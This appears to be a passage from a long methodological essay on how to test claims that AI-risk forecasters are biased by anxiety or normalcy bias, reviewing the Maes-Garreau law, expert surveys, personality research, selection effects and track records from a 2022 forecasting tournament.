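People may give different forecasts because they have different information or interpret the question differently. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for full automation of labor was 69 years later than for machines that outperform people at every task, although the two sound similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that definitions account for some but not all of the disagreement about AI. It notes that even colleagues with similar backgrounds and evidence often disagree sharply about the risk.

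Bias could produce that pattern, but so could different priors. Different priors are usually the strongest alternative explanation, because giving everyone the same facts and definitions doesn't remove them.

### First charge: concerned forecasters are anxiety-driven

The group could be everyone on a forecasting panel who had, by a set date, given AI catastrophe a probability of 10% or more. The cause is anxiety, which psychologists often measure with the Beck Anxiety Inventory, a questionnaire about how much 21 symptoms have bothered a person in the past week. The proposed mechanism is that anxious people tend to interpret ambiguous information negatively, a tendency that *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes. The direction is upwards, meaning that anxiety would raise the probability they give to catastrophe.

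The accuser still has to say which estimate is too high. In *What's the Risk?*, Hengen and Alpers (2019) had people estimate separately the chance of encountering a spider or snake and the chance that the encounter would end badly. Only the second estimate was correlated with fear. The equivalents for AI are the chance that very capable systems arrive and the chance of disaster if they do, and anxiety might raise one without affecting the other.

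The charge also needs a scope. *An investigation of whether patients with post-traumatic stress disorder overestimate the probability* (White, McManus and Ehlers, 2008) found that these patients overestimated the probability of traumatic events but not of bad events in general, so a narrow effect is quite possible. But if anxiety distorted only forecasts about AI, the result would look just like a high prior about AI. Track records on other subjects can test only the broader charge that anxiety inflates forecasts of frightening events generally.

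The rival explanation is that concerned forecasters start with a high prior for AI catastrophe and otherwise forecast like anyone else. Both explanations predict that these people will give high probabilities of catastrophe and raise them after alarming news. Both also predict that they will worry about AI, since a one-in-five chance of disaster is a reason to worry. The charge assumes that the anxiety came before the high estimates, and Armstrong and Sotala recommend making hidden assumptions of this sort explicit.

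Once the shared predictions are gone, three remain:

- Concerned forecasters overforecast frightening events outside AI, but not neutral ones.
- They respond less to reassuring news than to equally strong alarming news.
- Among people who know the same arguments, those who were more anxious beforehand end up with higher forecasts.

An unbiased person can easily look biased on these measures. Hahn and Harris explain that random error alone makes people overestimate rare events, since a probability can't go below zero. If an event has a 1% chance, a careless forecaster can be at most one percentage point too low but might be ten too high. Most frightening events are rare, so they have to be compared with neutral events that are equally rare.

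The test also needs many questions. Suppose the accuser predicts that the average signed error will be at least 0.05 higher on frightening events than on neutral ones, and that about one event in ten happens. With 100 independent questions of each kind, unbiased forecasters would show a gap that large by chance about one time in eight. With 400 of each kind, they would show it about one time in a hundred. The accuser might agree to drop this part of the charge if the gap is 0.01 or less, and to call the result undecided if it is between 0.01 and 0.05.

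Percentage points are a misleading measure of how strongly a forecaster responds to news. Suppose Ada, the invented forecaster from the earlier examples, gives catastrophe a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An alarming report that should double her odds takes her to 2 to 9, or 18%. An equally strong reassuring report should halve her odds to 1 to 18, or 5%. Ada has treated the two reports alike, yet she rose by about eight points after the alarming report and fell by about five after the reassuring one. The test should therefore compare odds. The accuser could predict that concerned forecasters will double their odds after the alarming report but divide them by less than 1.5 after the reassuring one, and concede if they divide them by 1.8 or more. Everyone would have to agree beforehand on how strong the reports are.

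To establish that anxiety came first, researchers could recruit people who have not yet formed a view on AI, measure their anxiety, give them all the same arguments and then ask for forecasts. The accuser might predict that the most anxious third will give forecasts at least 50% higher than the calmest third, and agree that roughly equal forecasts would count against the charge. This would test whether anxiety can raise newcomers' forecasts, but not whether it raised those of today's concerned forecasters.

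An accuser who means pessimism should measure pessimism. Booth, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure*, ask people how likely 12 misfortunes and 12 welcome events are to happen to them, and subtract one average from the other. None of the events involves AI, so the score does not depend on the forecast it is supposed to explain. People answer in words, from "would never happen to me" to "would definitely happen to me", because there is evidence that asking for numbers weakens the effect. Forecasters use numbers, so the accuser should probably expect a smaller effect and set the threshold to match.

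Fixing the direction of the prediction in advance is especially important here because past research could support either direction. *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* reports that more anxious firefighters took in more bad news, while *Large environmental changes reduce valence-dependent belief updating* links a lasting tendency to anxiety with larger responses to good news. An accuser who waited for the results before choosing a direction could cite whichever study matched them.

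Finally, skeptical forecasters answer the same questions and read the same reports. If they also respond less to reassuring news, and to the same degree as the worried forecasters, this may be a real bias, but it can't explain why one side is more worried than the other. If they underforecast frightening events, the accuser's own side is biased.

### Second charge: skeptics suffer normalcy bias

Here the group could be everyone on the same panel who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less. The usual definition of normalcy bias assumes that the danger is real, so the accuser needs to claim instead that skeptics rely too heavily on the recent past and therefore underestimate large changes of any kind, good or bad.

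Skeptics may instead have a different prior. Sarma and colleagues describe a group they call economic skeptics, who doubt that advanced AI would transform the economy quickly, because factories, regulation and organizational habits would slow it down. The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is a general belief, often correct, that large changes are rare in every field.

The charge and this general prior agree on a good deal. Both predict low forecasts of catastrophe and low forecasts of upheaval elsewhere. Both predict that one warning will barely move the AI forecast, since a skeptic who starts at 1% and doubles the odds only reaches 2%. What distinguishes the charge is that skeptics should

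- underforecast large changes in several fields,
- revise late after a trend breaks, and
- make forecasts that are too close to "no change".

We can also test for normalcy bias by looking at economic skeptics' forecasts. A skeptic who expects capable AI soon should forecast large gains on tests of AI ability but slow economic growth, whereas normalcy bias should lower both forecasts.

A fair test also has to take its questions from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, and keep the upheavals that never happened. Suppose Ben, the invented forecaster whose probabilities ran low, gives ten possible upheavals a 30% chance each and three of them happen. His calibration is perfect, but a critic who counts only the three that happened will find a signed error of −0.7 for each, which makes his forecasts look too low.

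It is easy to make the same mistake when testing whether forecasts are too close to "no change". Large changes usually turn out larger than people forecast, because even an excellent forecaster can't foresee every surprise. It is better to sort the cases by what Ben forecast than by what happened. If he forecasts a 10% rise on many occasions and the rise that follows averages 20%, his forecasts are too close to "no change".

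Testing whether Ben revises his forecasts too late requires a benchmark. Suppose something grows by 10% a year for a decade and then by 30% a year. Ben's forecast of 10% for the first year of faster growth is reasonable. For the next three years, a simple rule that averages the previous three years' growth would forecast about 17%, 23% and 30%. If Ben forecasts 11%, 13% and 15%, he is slow by comparison, though he would have beaten the rule if growth had dropped back to 10% after the first jump. The test therefore has to include temporary jumps as well as lasting ones, or caution will always look like a mistake.

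According to Hahn and Harris, an error is a harmful bias only if it appears on average, occurs across different contexts, and reduces accuracy. An accuser could test these conditions by predicting that skeptics' average signed error on large changes will be −0.05 or lower in at least four of five fields (say, epidemics, elections, markets, energy and computing). He would also predict that skeptics will take at least twice as long as the benchmark to catch up after a break, and that their Brier scores on large changes will be worse as a result. If their errors fell on both sides of zero and they kept pace with the benchmark, he would withdraw the charge.

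Concerned forecasters then take the same test, which might show that they make the opposite error, such as overrating large changes or treating every blip as a break in the trend. If they are as slow to recognize change as the skeptics, slowness doesn't explain the disagreement about AI.

### The predictions side by side

In the table, "no test" marks cells where a charge and its rival predict the same thing, so no result there could distinguish between them.

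| | Comparisons of people | Track records | Revisions | Responses to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecasters are anxiety-driven | Earlier anxiety goes with higher AI forecasts among people who know the same arguments | Too high on frightening events, but not on equally rare neutral ones | No test: AI forecasts rise after a run of alarming news | Odds move less on reassuring news than on equally strong alarming news |
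| Skeptics suffer normalcy bias | No test: skeptics expect less upheaval than others in most fields | Too low on large changes in several fields; too close to "no change" | Later than the benchmark after a break in trend | Odds move less on warnings than on equally strong reassuring news |
| Rival: a different prior | Earlier anxiety makes no difference; a general prior against large changes lowers forecasts in most fields | No consistent lean outside AI | AI forecasts rise after a run of alarming news; revisions keep pace with the benchmark | Odds move equally on equally strong news in either direction |

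When a charge of bias makes no distinctive prediction, the accuser can sometimes supply one by making the charge more specific. Someone who alleges anxiety could predict a distinctive pattern of revisions, in which forecasts jump after every scare and fall back within a few months. Someone who alleges normalcy bias would need to measure how heavily people rely on the recent past without using their forecasts to do so.

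### How a restated charge escapes its test

An accuser who dislikes the result can make the charge untestable again, most simply by changing the group it applies to. If the concerned forecasters on the panel turn out to be no more anxious than anyone else, he can say he meant the people who post about doom online. If the skeptics revise their forecasts promptly, someone who accused them of denial can say he meant other skeptics. Each accuser may be right about the new group, but that is a new charge that no one has tested. And if he counts only people who show the bias as members of the group, the charge is true by definition.

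Adding conditions has the same effect. Hahn and Harris recall a 2011 report that thinking about meat makes people selfish, based on data the researcher later admitted fabricating. They imagine fifty attempts to repeat the study. A determined believer could explain every failure by adding conditions, and would end up with ones such as "the date, time and experimenter". Hahn and Harris object only to conditions that someone adds afterwards to save a theory, not to those that follow from it. In the anxiety charge, the condition that anxiety matters more when the news is ambiguous follows from the mechanism, but an exception for a particular panel has no such basis.

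A critic can also switch to a second bias when the first charge fails. *the psychology of ai doom* suggests that attention and praise encourage some people to become more alarmist over time, and adds that people feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before. Either may well be true of some people. But together they explain both a forecast that rises and one that stays the same, so only a fall would count against them. Similarly, a critic of skeptics can blame normalcy bias when skeptics revise their forecasts late and fear for their reputations when they revise on time. The remedy is to treat the second bias as a separate charge and test it through the six steps with new evidence, because the results that suggested it can't also confirm it.

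An accuser whose prediction fails can still appeal to the unconscious. If concerned forecasters score as calm on the questionnaire, the accuser can reply that they have repressed their anxiety. Thelot's wording allows this reply, as does the talk of early trauma on LessWrong, and Rosenberg's "defense mechanism" allows a similar one for those who accuse skeptics. But charges about hidden causes can still be tested. If a repressed fear distorts forecasts, the track-record test should detect the distortion, since it doesn't depend on what forecasters say they feel. The accuser only has to say beforehand where the hidden cause will show, and drop the charge if it doesn't.

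People who defend the accused can also use priors to explain away each failure. If concerned forecasters overrate epidemics as well as AI, a defender can say that they have a high prior about epidemics, and others about wars and crashes. A skeptic who underrates change in five fields could likewise claim a low prior for each. Anyone who needs a separate prior for each failure has conceded that the errors lean in one direction, as the charge alleged, and is disputing only the cause.

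## Comparing people: does the supposed cause go with the forecast?

If a cause distorts forecasts, people who have more of it should forecast differently from people who have less. Researchers have checked one bias charge about AI this way from start to finish, the "Maes-Garreau law", which says that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The charge is aimed at enthusiasts, not at today's concerned or skeptical forecasters, but the example shows what such a test involves and how much can go wrong.

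### The Maes-Garreau law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, which is known as uploading. They believed that a superhuman AI would quickly work out how, so they only had to stay alive until someone built one. In 1993 Maes gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and each person's predicted date matched the year they would turn seventy.

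Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. The result is known mainly because Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, quoted Brooks's account in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) and based a law on it. The law is also named after Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope and thought it extended to other technologies. Kelly's law reads, "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point". The point is the latest date a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who made it.

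This is a much weaker claim than Maes's. She reported that the dates cluster at the end of the predictor's life, while Kelly's law allows any date before then. A thirty-year-old who expects AI in five years fits Kelly's law but not Maes's pattern. Kelly also collected predictions of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine, and found that half of them fell within the predictor's lifetime. But he assumed that everyone would live to 100, which gives a forty-year-old another sixty years. Many predictions would fall within that span whatever the reason for them.

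According to Maes's version of the charge, the wish to avoid death pulls the forecasts of people who publicly predict uploading towards the end of their own lives. Their forecasts should then vary with their age. If everyone expects AI to arrive when they are about eighty, a thirty-year-old will put it fifty years away and a sixty-year-old twenty. If people instead base their forecasts on the evidence, their age should make little difference.

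Even a perfect match would not have proved that fear of death was the cause. Kelly himself suggests that people find it hard to imagine the world after they die, and so place whatever they can imagine before their death. Someone content to die would then give similar dates.

### Testing the law against chance

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions compiled by researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. For 55 predictions it was possible to estimate when the predictor would die, and only 12 of those (22%) put human-level AI within five years of that date. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law was false.

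They did not say what percentage chance alone would produce, and 22% means little without it. Armstrong had posted an earlier version of the result in *AI timeline predictions*, where a reader asked whether pairing ages and predictions at random would give similar numbers. The only answer was that it looked roughly that way.

The discussion under the post lists the gap between each person's predicted date for AI and their expected date of death for 37 people, assuming a life expectancy of 80, which is enough to work out a rough baseline. The middle rows of this table each cover eleven years.

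| When the person expected AI | People (of 37) |
|---|---|
| More than 27 years before their expected death | 4 |
| 17 to 27 years before | 4 |
| 6 to 16 years before | 7 |
| Within 5 years either way | 6 |
| 6 to 16 years after | 4 |
| 17 to 27 years after | 2 |
| More than 27 years after | 10 |

If people timed their forecasts to match their own deaths, the fourth row should have noticeably more people than the rows on either side, but it doesn't. The fourth row has 16%, and the rows on either side average 15%, or 5.5 people.

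Suppose a third of the 37 had based their AI forecasts on when they expected to die, and the rest had landed in that row 15% of the time. The row would then contain about 16 people instead of 6, and a shortfall that large would hardly ever happen by chance. If only one in ten had done so, the row would contain about 9, and 6 would be unremarkable. The data therefore rule out a common habit, but a few people may still have forecast this way.

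Predictions cluster slightly in the years before the predictor's expected death, but this needs no psychological explanation. On these assumptions, a fifty-year-old has thirty years left, so a prediction of AI in twenty years falls ten years before death even if the predictor never thought about dying. This may explain the very weak tendency Armstrong noticed for fifty-year-olds to predict AI just within their lifetimes.

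The data don't support Kelly's weaker law either, which says that most people expect AI within their lifetimes. When the analysis counted one prediction per person, 19 of 46 people expected this, fewer than half. Younger people were more likely to expect it, which is unsurprising because they have more years ahead of them.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, tested the law differently. It removed duplicates, survey summaries and some other unsuitable entries from the database and added a few predictions, for a total of 65. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation between a person's age and their predicted time to AI is −0.017, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. If everyone predicted AI for the year of their own death, the correlation would be close to −1.

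The correlation is based on 65 predictions, so its true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.23. A few people also predicted dates centuries ahead, and such outliers can hide a relationship among everyone else. The result may be compatible with a weak form of the law, but not with anything like the perfect match that Brooks described.

### Whether human-level AI was the right event

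AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* offers a defense of the original claim. If the motive is to avoid death, the effect should be strongest for events that could save someone's life. Uploading and the Singularity might do that, but human-level AI would not directly. So the law could hold for uploading and fail for AI.

Changing the predicted event is fair here, although doing so after a failed test often makes a charge untestable. The change follows from the proposed motive, and Maes originally studied predictions of uploading. It doesn't help Kelly's version, which covered favorable predictions about technology in general. It also doesn't apply to people who think, as Maes's colleagues did, that uploading would follow almost immediately after superhuman AI.

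The obvious next step is to collect dated predictions of uploading, with the predictors' ages, and repeat the comparison. Until someone does, Maes's own claim rests on a secondhand account of data that no longer exist. Its extension to human-level AI has been easier to check and has held up poorly.

### Always twenty years away

An older joke holds that AI is always about twenty years off. The charge behind it, as Armstrong and Sotala describe it, is that a date fifteen to twenty-five years ahead is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far away to embarrass them during their career.

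Here the data seemed to give more support to the charge of bias. Of 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

However, the range was partly chosen to fit the data. Armstrong began with the stereotype that new technology is always 20 to 30 years away, found that it did not quite hold, and observed that 15 to 25 years would fit. Most sets of predictions cluster somewhere, so a peak is weak evidence for any particular explanation of it. The career explanation also seems to imply that older people can safely name earlier dates, because they will retire sooner, but the correlation of −0.017 gives no sign of this.

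"Always" is doubtful as well. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between when people made a prediction and how far ahead they put AI. But most of the predictions come from a decade or two, which is too short to show what happens in the long run. The six from before 1980 were all shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen one time in 64 if each had an even chance of being shorter.

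The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had reached their prediction, and 62 predictions were marked "expert authority", the same as the supposed number of experts. Several people, including Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they had cited reasons on one occasion and relied on their authority on another. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

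AI Impacts had sorted the predictors into four groups, and Armstrong used those groups to count again. One group, AGI researchers, consists of people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
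| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", while Grace thought the groups looked fairly different. Both descriptions fit the table, though the numbers in each group are small. Because of the error, the claim that experts and laypeople are indistinguishable no longer stands. That claim had been the paper's most quoted argument against trusting experts on this question. The error doesn't affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which used ages and dates but not the expert column.

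### Familiarity with the arguments

Another complaint is that AI researchers dismiss the danger because they don't know the arguments for it. This alleges ignorance rather than bias, but surveys of today's experts can help test it in the same way, by comparing people. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people working in AI, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

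Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. In total, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

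People who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated" (correlation −0.23). The contrast was larger for familiarity with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

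Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That may be so, but a correlation of −0.23 leaves about 95% of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Much of the correlation could also come from the ten or so safety researchers, who know these terms through their work. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. It would help to know whether the correlation holds without the safety researchers.

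Concern could also lead to familiarity. A researcher who starts to worry about AI will probably read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, while one who thinks the worry is silly has little reason to. Field gave each participant one of four short passages at random, three of them warnings about technology and one a news article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were too small to distinguish from chance. That counts a little against the idea that skeptics only lack information, but people learn much less from a few minutes' reading than from studying the literature.

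The survey also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, which fits the other side's charge that they are out of touch with how real systems work. Anyone who uses Field's data to call skeptics ignorant should accept this result too.

### Wanting AI soon and expecting it soon

AI Impacts treats the Maes-Garreau law as one easily checked case of wishful thinking and suggests another check. If people believe what they would like to believe, those who think AI will be good for society should also expect it sooner. Published results on this are hard to find, but any survey that includes both questions could provide them.

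Field's survey comes close. Field asked people when they wanted AGI, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Those who wanted it soon tended to be less worried about catastrophe, and this was among the strongest correlations in the data. But someone who thinks AGI is safe has good reason to want it soon, so the preference may result from the forecast.

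The safety researchers' answers are better evidence. Most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", yet they agreed least with the statement that it was too far away to worry about. They averaged 1.86, compared with 3.18 for academics and 2.93 for industry staff. They were also the most likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI. The group least eager for AGI thus seems to consider it nearest, which is the opposite of wishful thinking. This evidence is limited because the group was tiny and the statement combines how far away AGI is with how much it matters.

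### Anxiety and personality

If the charge that anxiety drives concerned forecasters is right, anxious people should give higher probabilities of catastrophe. Several recent studies relate personality to opinions about AI. Most of them measure neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards worry and low mood, and most record people's attitudes to AI rather than the probabilities they give to catastrophe.

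*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the study closest to the charge, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. They surveyed 402 American adults in June 2023 about AI, personality and loneliness. More neurotic or lonelier people had less favorable views of AI's large-scale impact, while agreeable and socially confident people had more favorable ones. Most participants rejected statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

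That wording is a problem for anyone who wants to use the result as evidence of bias. Neurotic people worry more about most things, so they will tend to agree with a sentence that begins "I worry". Two people may both put the chance of an AI takeover at 2% while only one worries about it. The study would count them as having different views of AI, although their forecasts are the same.

Where researchers report the size of the relationship, it is small. *GAAIS-J*, which tests a Japanese questionnaire on attitudes to AI, finds that neuroticism has a correlation of 0.141 with negative attitudes to generative AI and −0.172 with positive ones. With a correlation of 0.141, about 55 of every 100 people with above-average neuroticism would also be more negative than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Conscientiousness and openness to new experience were more closely related to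 positive attitudes, with a correlation of 0.302 each.

If neuroticism raises forecasts of catastrophe, with a correlation of 0.15, and forecasts vary so widely that one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) multiplies the odds by ten, then people one standard deviation above average in neuroticism would on average give about twice the odds of people one standard deviation below. That could turn a 1% forecast into 2%. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by eleven, so an effect like this would explain only a small part of the gap between concerned and skeptical forecasters. The effect among forecasters might be larger, but the accuser would have to show it.

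Findings on other personality traits are less consistent. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found that less extraverted women were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity, though earlier research had suggested that introverts think more favorably of AI.

Some of the charges concern religion rather than anxiety, such as Amodei's complaint about quasi-religious thinking. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reports that a third of the Americans surveyed by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues felt the world would end in their lifetimes. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* adds that those who felt the end was near rated global threats as more severe. But so did people who thought humans would cause the end, and nonreligious participants had very little belief in a divine cause. The study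 shows that general beliefs about the end of the world correlate with judgments of particular risks. It can't show which came first, since a person who thinks nuclear war and AI are serious threats has a reason to think the end may be near.

### What a correlation leaves open

Suppose a better study finds that concerned forecasters are more anxious than skeptics. The forecast might have caused the anxiety. Ada, the invented forecaster with the high probabilities, could read the arguments calmly, settle on 15% and then start sleeping badly. A questionnaire about her symptoms in the past week would record the anxiety but not its cause. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, allows for causes in both directions. It says that a tendency to interpret uncertain events as catastrophes may reinforce fear about humanity's future, and that warnings from prominent experts may do so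 too.

Measuring a lasting trait such as neuroticism reduces this problem, since a new belief is less likely to change such a trait. Some of the problem remains, because people base their descriptions of their personalities partly on how they have felt lately.

Ada's job could also have caused both her forecast and her anxiety. If she joined an AI safety organization, she would hear more arguments for high risk and might also find the work stressful. The two would rise together even if neither affected the other.

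In the MIRI data, AGI researchers since 2000 gave a median date of 2033 for human-level AI, while other AI researchers gave 2051. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* attributes much of such optimism to selection, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field. People who volunteered a prediction in public also tended to name dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, probably because those with surprising views are keener to share them.

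Selection can create a misleading correlation or hide a real one. Imagine 1,000 people, half of them anxious and half with high forecasts, where the two traits are unrelated. Suppose 20% of those with at least one of these traits take up work on AI risk, but 2% of everyone else does.

| | In the population | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious, high forecast | 250 | 50 |
| Anxious, low forecast | 250 | 50 |
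| Calm, high forecast | 250 | 50 |
| Calm, low forecast | 250 | 5 |

Within the field, 50% of the anxious people have high forecasts, compared with 91% of the calm ones. A researcher who surveyed only the field would think that anxiety makes people less worried about AI, when it has no effect. The same kind of selection could hide a real effect of anxiety, so a survey that found no link between anxiety and forecasts would not clear the concerned forecasters of the charge of bias.

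Selection can also filter out anxious people. A commenter on *EA survey personality traits in the EA community* suggests that effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, has features that put off people high in neuroticism. If that is right, comparing its members with the public could make concern about AI appear linked to low neuroticism.

Samples of the general public avoid this but have a different weakness. Most people have never tried to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so their answers may depend heavily on mood. A forecaster who has spent months on the question might be less affected by mood, or might have spent those months on it because of anxiety, and we can't learn which from a survey of the public.

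Finally, if calmer people give lower forecasts of risk, that correlation supports both sides' charges equally. Critics of concerned forecasters will say that anxious people exaggerate the danger, and critics of skeptics will say that calm people overlook it. We can find out which of them is wrong only by comparing the forecasts with what happens.

### A study that could separate the explanations

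Some of these questions could be answered byَextending the earlier idea of measuring newcomers' anxiety before they have a view on AI, and following the same people for several years. Researchers would include some people likely to take up forecasting or AI research, and would also measure general pessimism. They would then ask everyone for a probability of AI catastrophe by a fixed date, and repeat all the questions every six months. They would also record what people had read and where they worked.

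Research on the pandemic offers a precedent. *How personality traits shape susceptibility to mental distress in times of crisis* used data from 2019 to 2024 from a representative American panel, which followed people from before COVID to well after it. Average distress partly receded, and neuroticism was the most reliable predictor of who would remain distressed. The study measured people's distress, not the accuracy of their beliefs, but a panel on AI could work the same way, with a frightening incident or a sudden advance in place of the virus.

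The analysis would ask whether earlier anxiety predicts later forecasts, and whether earlier forecasts predict later anxiety. Let A be a person's anxiety and F their forecast, in log-odds so that doubling the odds counts the same at 1% as at 10%. The numbers 1 and 2 mark an earlier and a later survey:

F2 = a + b × F1 + c × A1 + error

A2 = d + e × A1 + g × F1 + error

The other letters are constants to estimate from the data. If c is positive, people who were more anxious at the start ended up with higher forecasts than others who started with the same forecast, as they would if the charge were right. If g is positive, people with higher forecasts became more anxious, as they would if the belief caused the anxiety. Both could be positive. If c is close to zero and g isn't, the accuser has reversed cause and effect.

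To deal with selection, the researchers would need to keep surveying everyone, whether or not they went into AI. They could then see whether anxious people are more likely to enter the field, and whether forecasts rise before or after people join. Detecting a correlation of 0.15 with reasonable confidence takes about 350 people, and a real study would need many more because some will drop out and only a few will ever work on AI.

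Even this would not be conclusive. An event between surveys, such as losing a job to automation, could raise both anxiety and forecasts, and a lasting difference between people that nobody measured could be mistaken for an effect of anxiety. The researchers could reduce the second problem by comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones, to see, for example, whether Ada's forecast rose after periods when she was more anxious than usual.

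The same panel could test the charge against skeptics if it also measured how heavily people rely on the recent past. Participants could forecast each new value in an invented series of numbers unrelated to AI. Some would be slow to notice when the trend changed. If normalcy bias explains low forecasts of AI catastrophe, those people should give lower forecasts in later surveys than others who began with the same forecast and read the same arguments.

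## Track records: which way did each side err?

To find out whether anxious people exaggerate danger or calm people overlook it, we need their forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. If a group is biased, its average signed error (stated probability minus outcome) should stay above or below zero as questions accumulate.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster, Ada, gives a 30% chance to every event on a long list, but such events happen 20% of the time. Her average signed error will probably be close to +0.10. On a short list, luck can hide a real bias or make an unbiased forecaster look biased.

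A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.46 if Ada's 30% is right and 0.40 if the true rate is 20%. For the average of n independent questions, we divide by √n. A reasonable test should wrongly convict an unbiased forecaster at most 5% of the time and catch a biased one at least 80% of the time. These requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations, so the ten-point gap has to satisfy

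0.10 = (1.96 × 0.46 + 0.84 × 0.40) / √n

which gives n ≈ 153. The number depends heavily on the size of the error.

| Average forecast | True rate | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | about 640 |
| 30% | 20% | about 150 |
| 30% | 10% | about 35 |

With 38 questions, the test would catch Ada's ten-point error only about one time in five.

Forecasting questions about AI provide less evidence than their number suggests because their outcomes are correlated. When a new generation of models is better than expected, scores on math, coding and reading tests rise together. If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 150 questions and a modest ρ of 0.1, that is about nine. Adding questions hardly helps, since the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or ten. A good test therefore needs questions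 from different years and subjects.

Adding forecasters does not solve the problem either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) calculated the average signed errors of three AI language models on 568 settled questions. The averages ranged from +0.07 to +0.14, and if the questions were independent, even +0.07 would be about four standard errors from zero. But the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 with each other, so by the same formula the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

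The models in Spiro's study leaned towards "yes" regardless of topic. This differs from exaggerating danger, because "yes" might mean a war in one question and a peace treaty in the next. To test a charge of bias about AI, one has to reverse some questions before averaging, so that "yes" always means faster progress, or always means more harm.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest relevant record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

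In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median domain expert (someone forecasting in their own field) gave it 6%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, which the superforecasters gave only a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100.

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results, including those for four tests of AI. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The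 table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If we count each result as an event that happened, the average signed error is about −0.90 for the superforecasters and −0.75 for the other group. These figures overstate the bias because they cover only events that happened. A full test would also have to average in the other indicators of AI progress among the 38 questions.

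Comparing the groups with each other is fairer, since they faced the same results. Each of the four tests favors the experts by a likelihood ratio of between two and four. If the tests were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65. But they all depended on the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so together they are closer to a single test, which would give a ratio of about 3.

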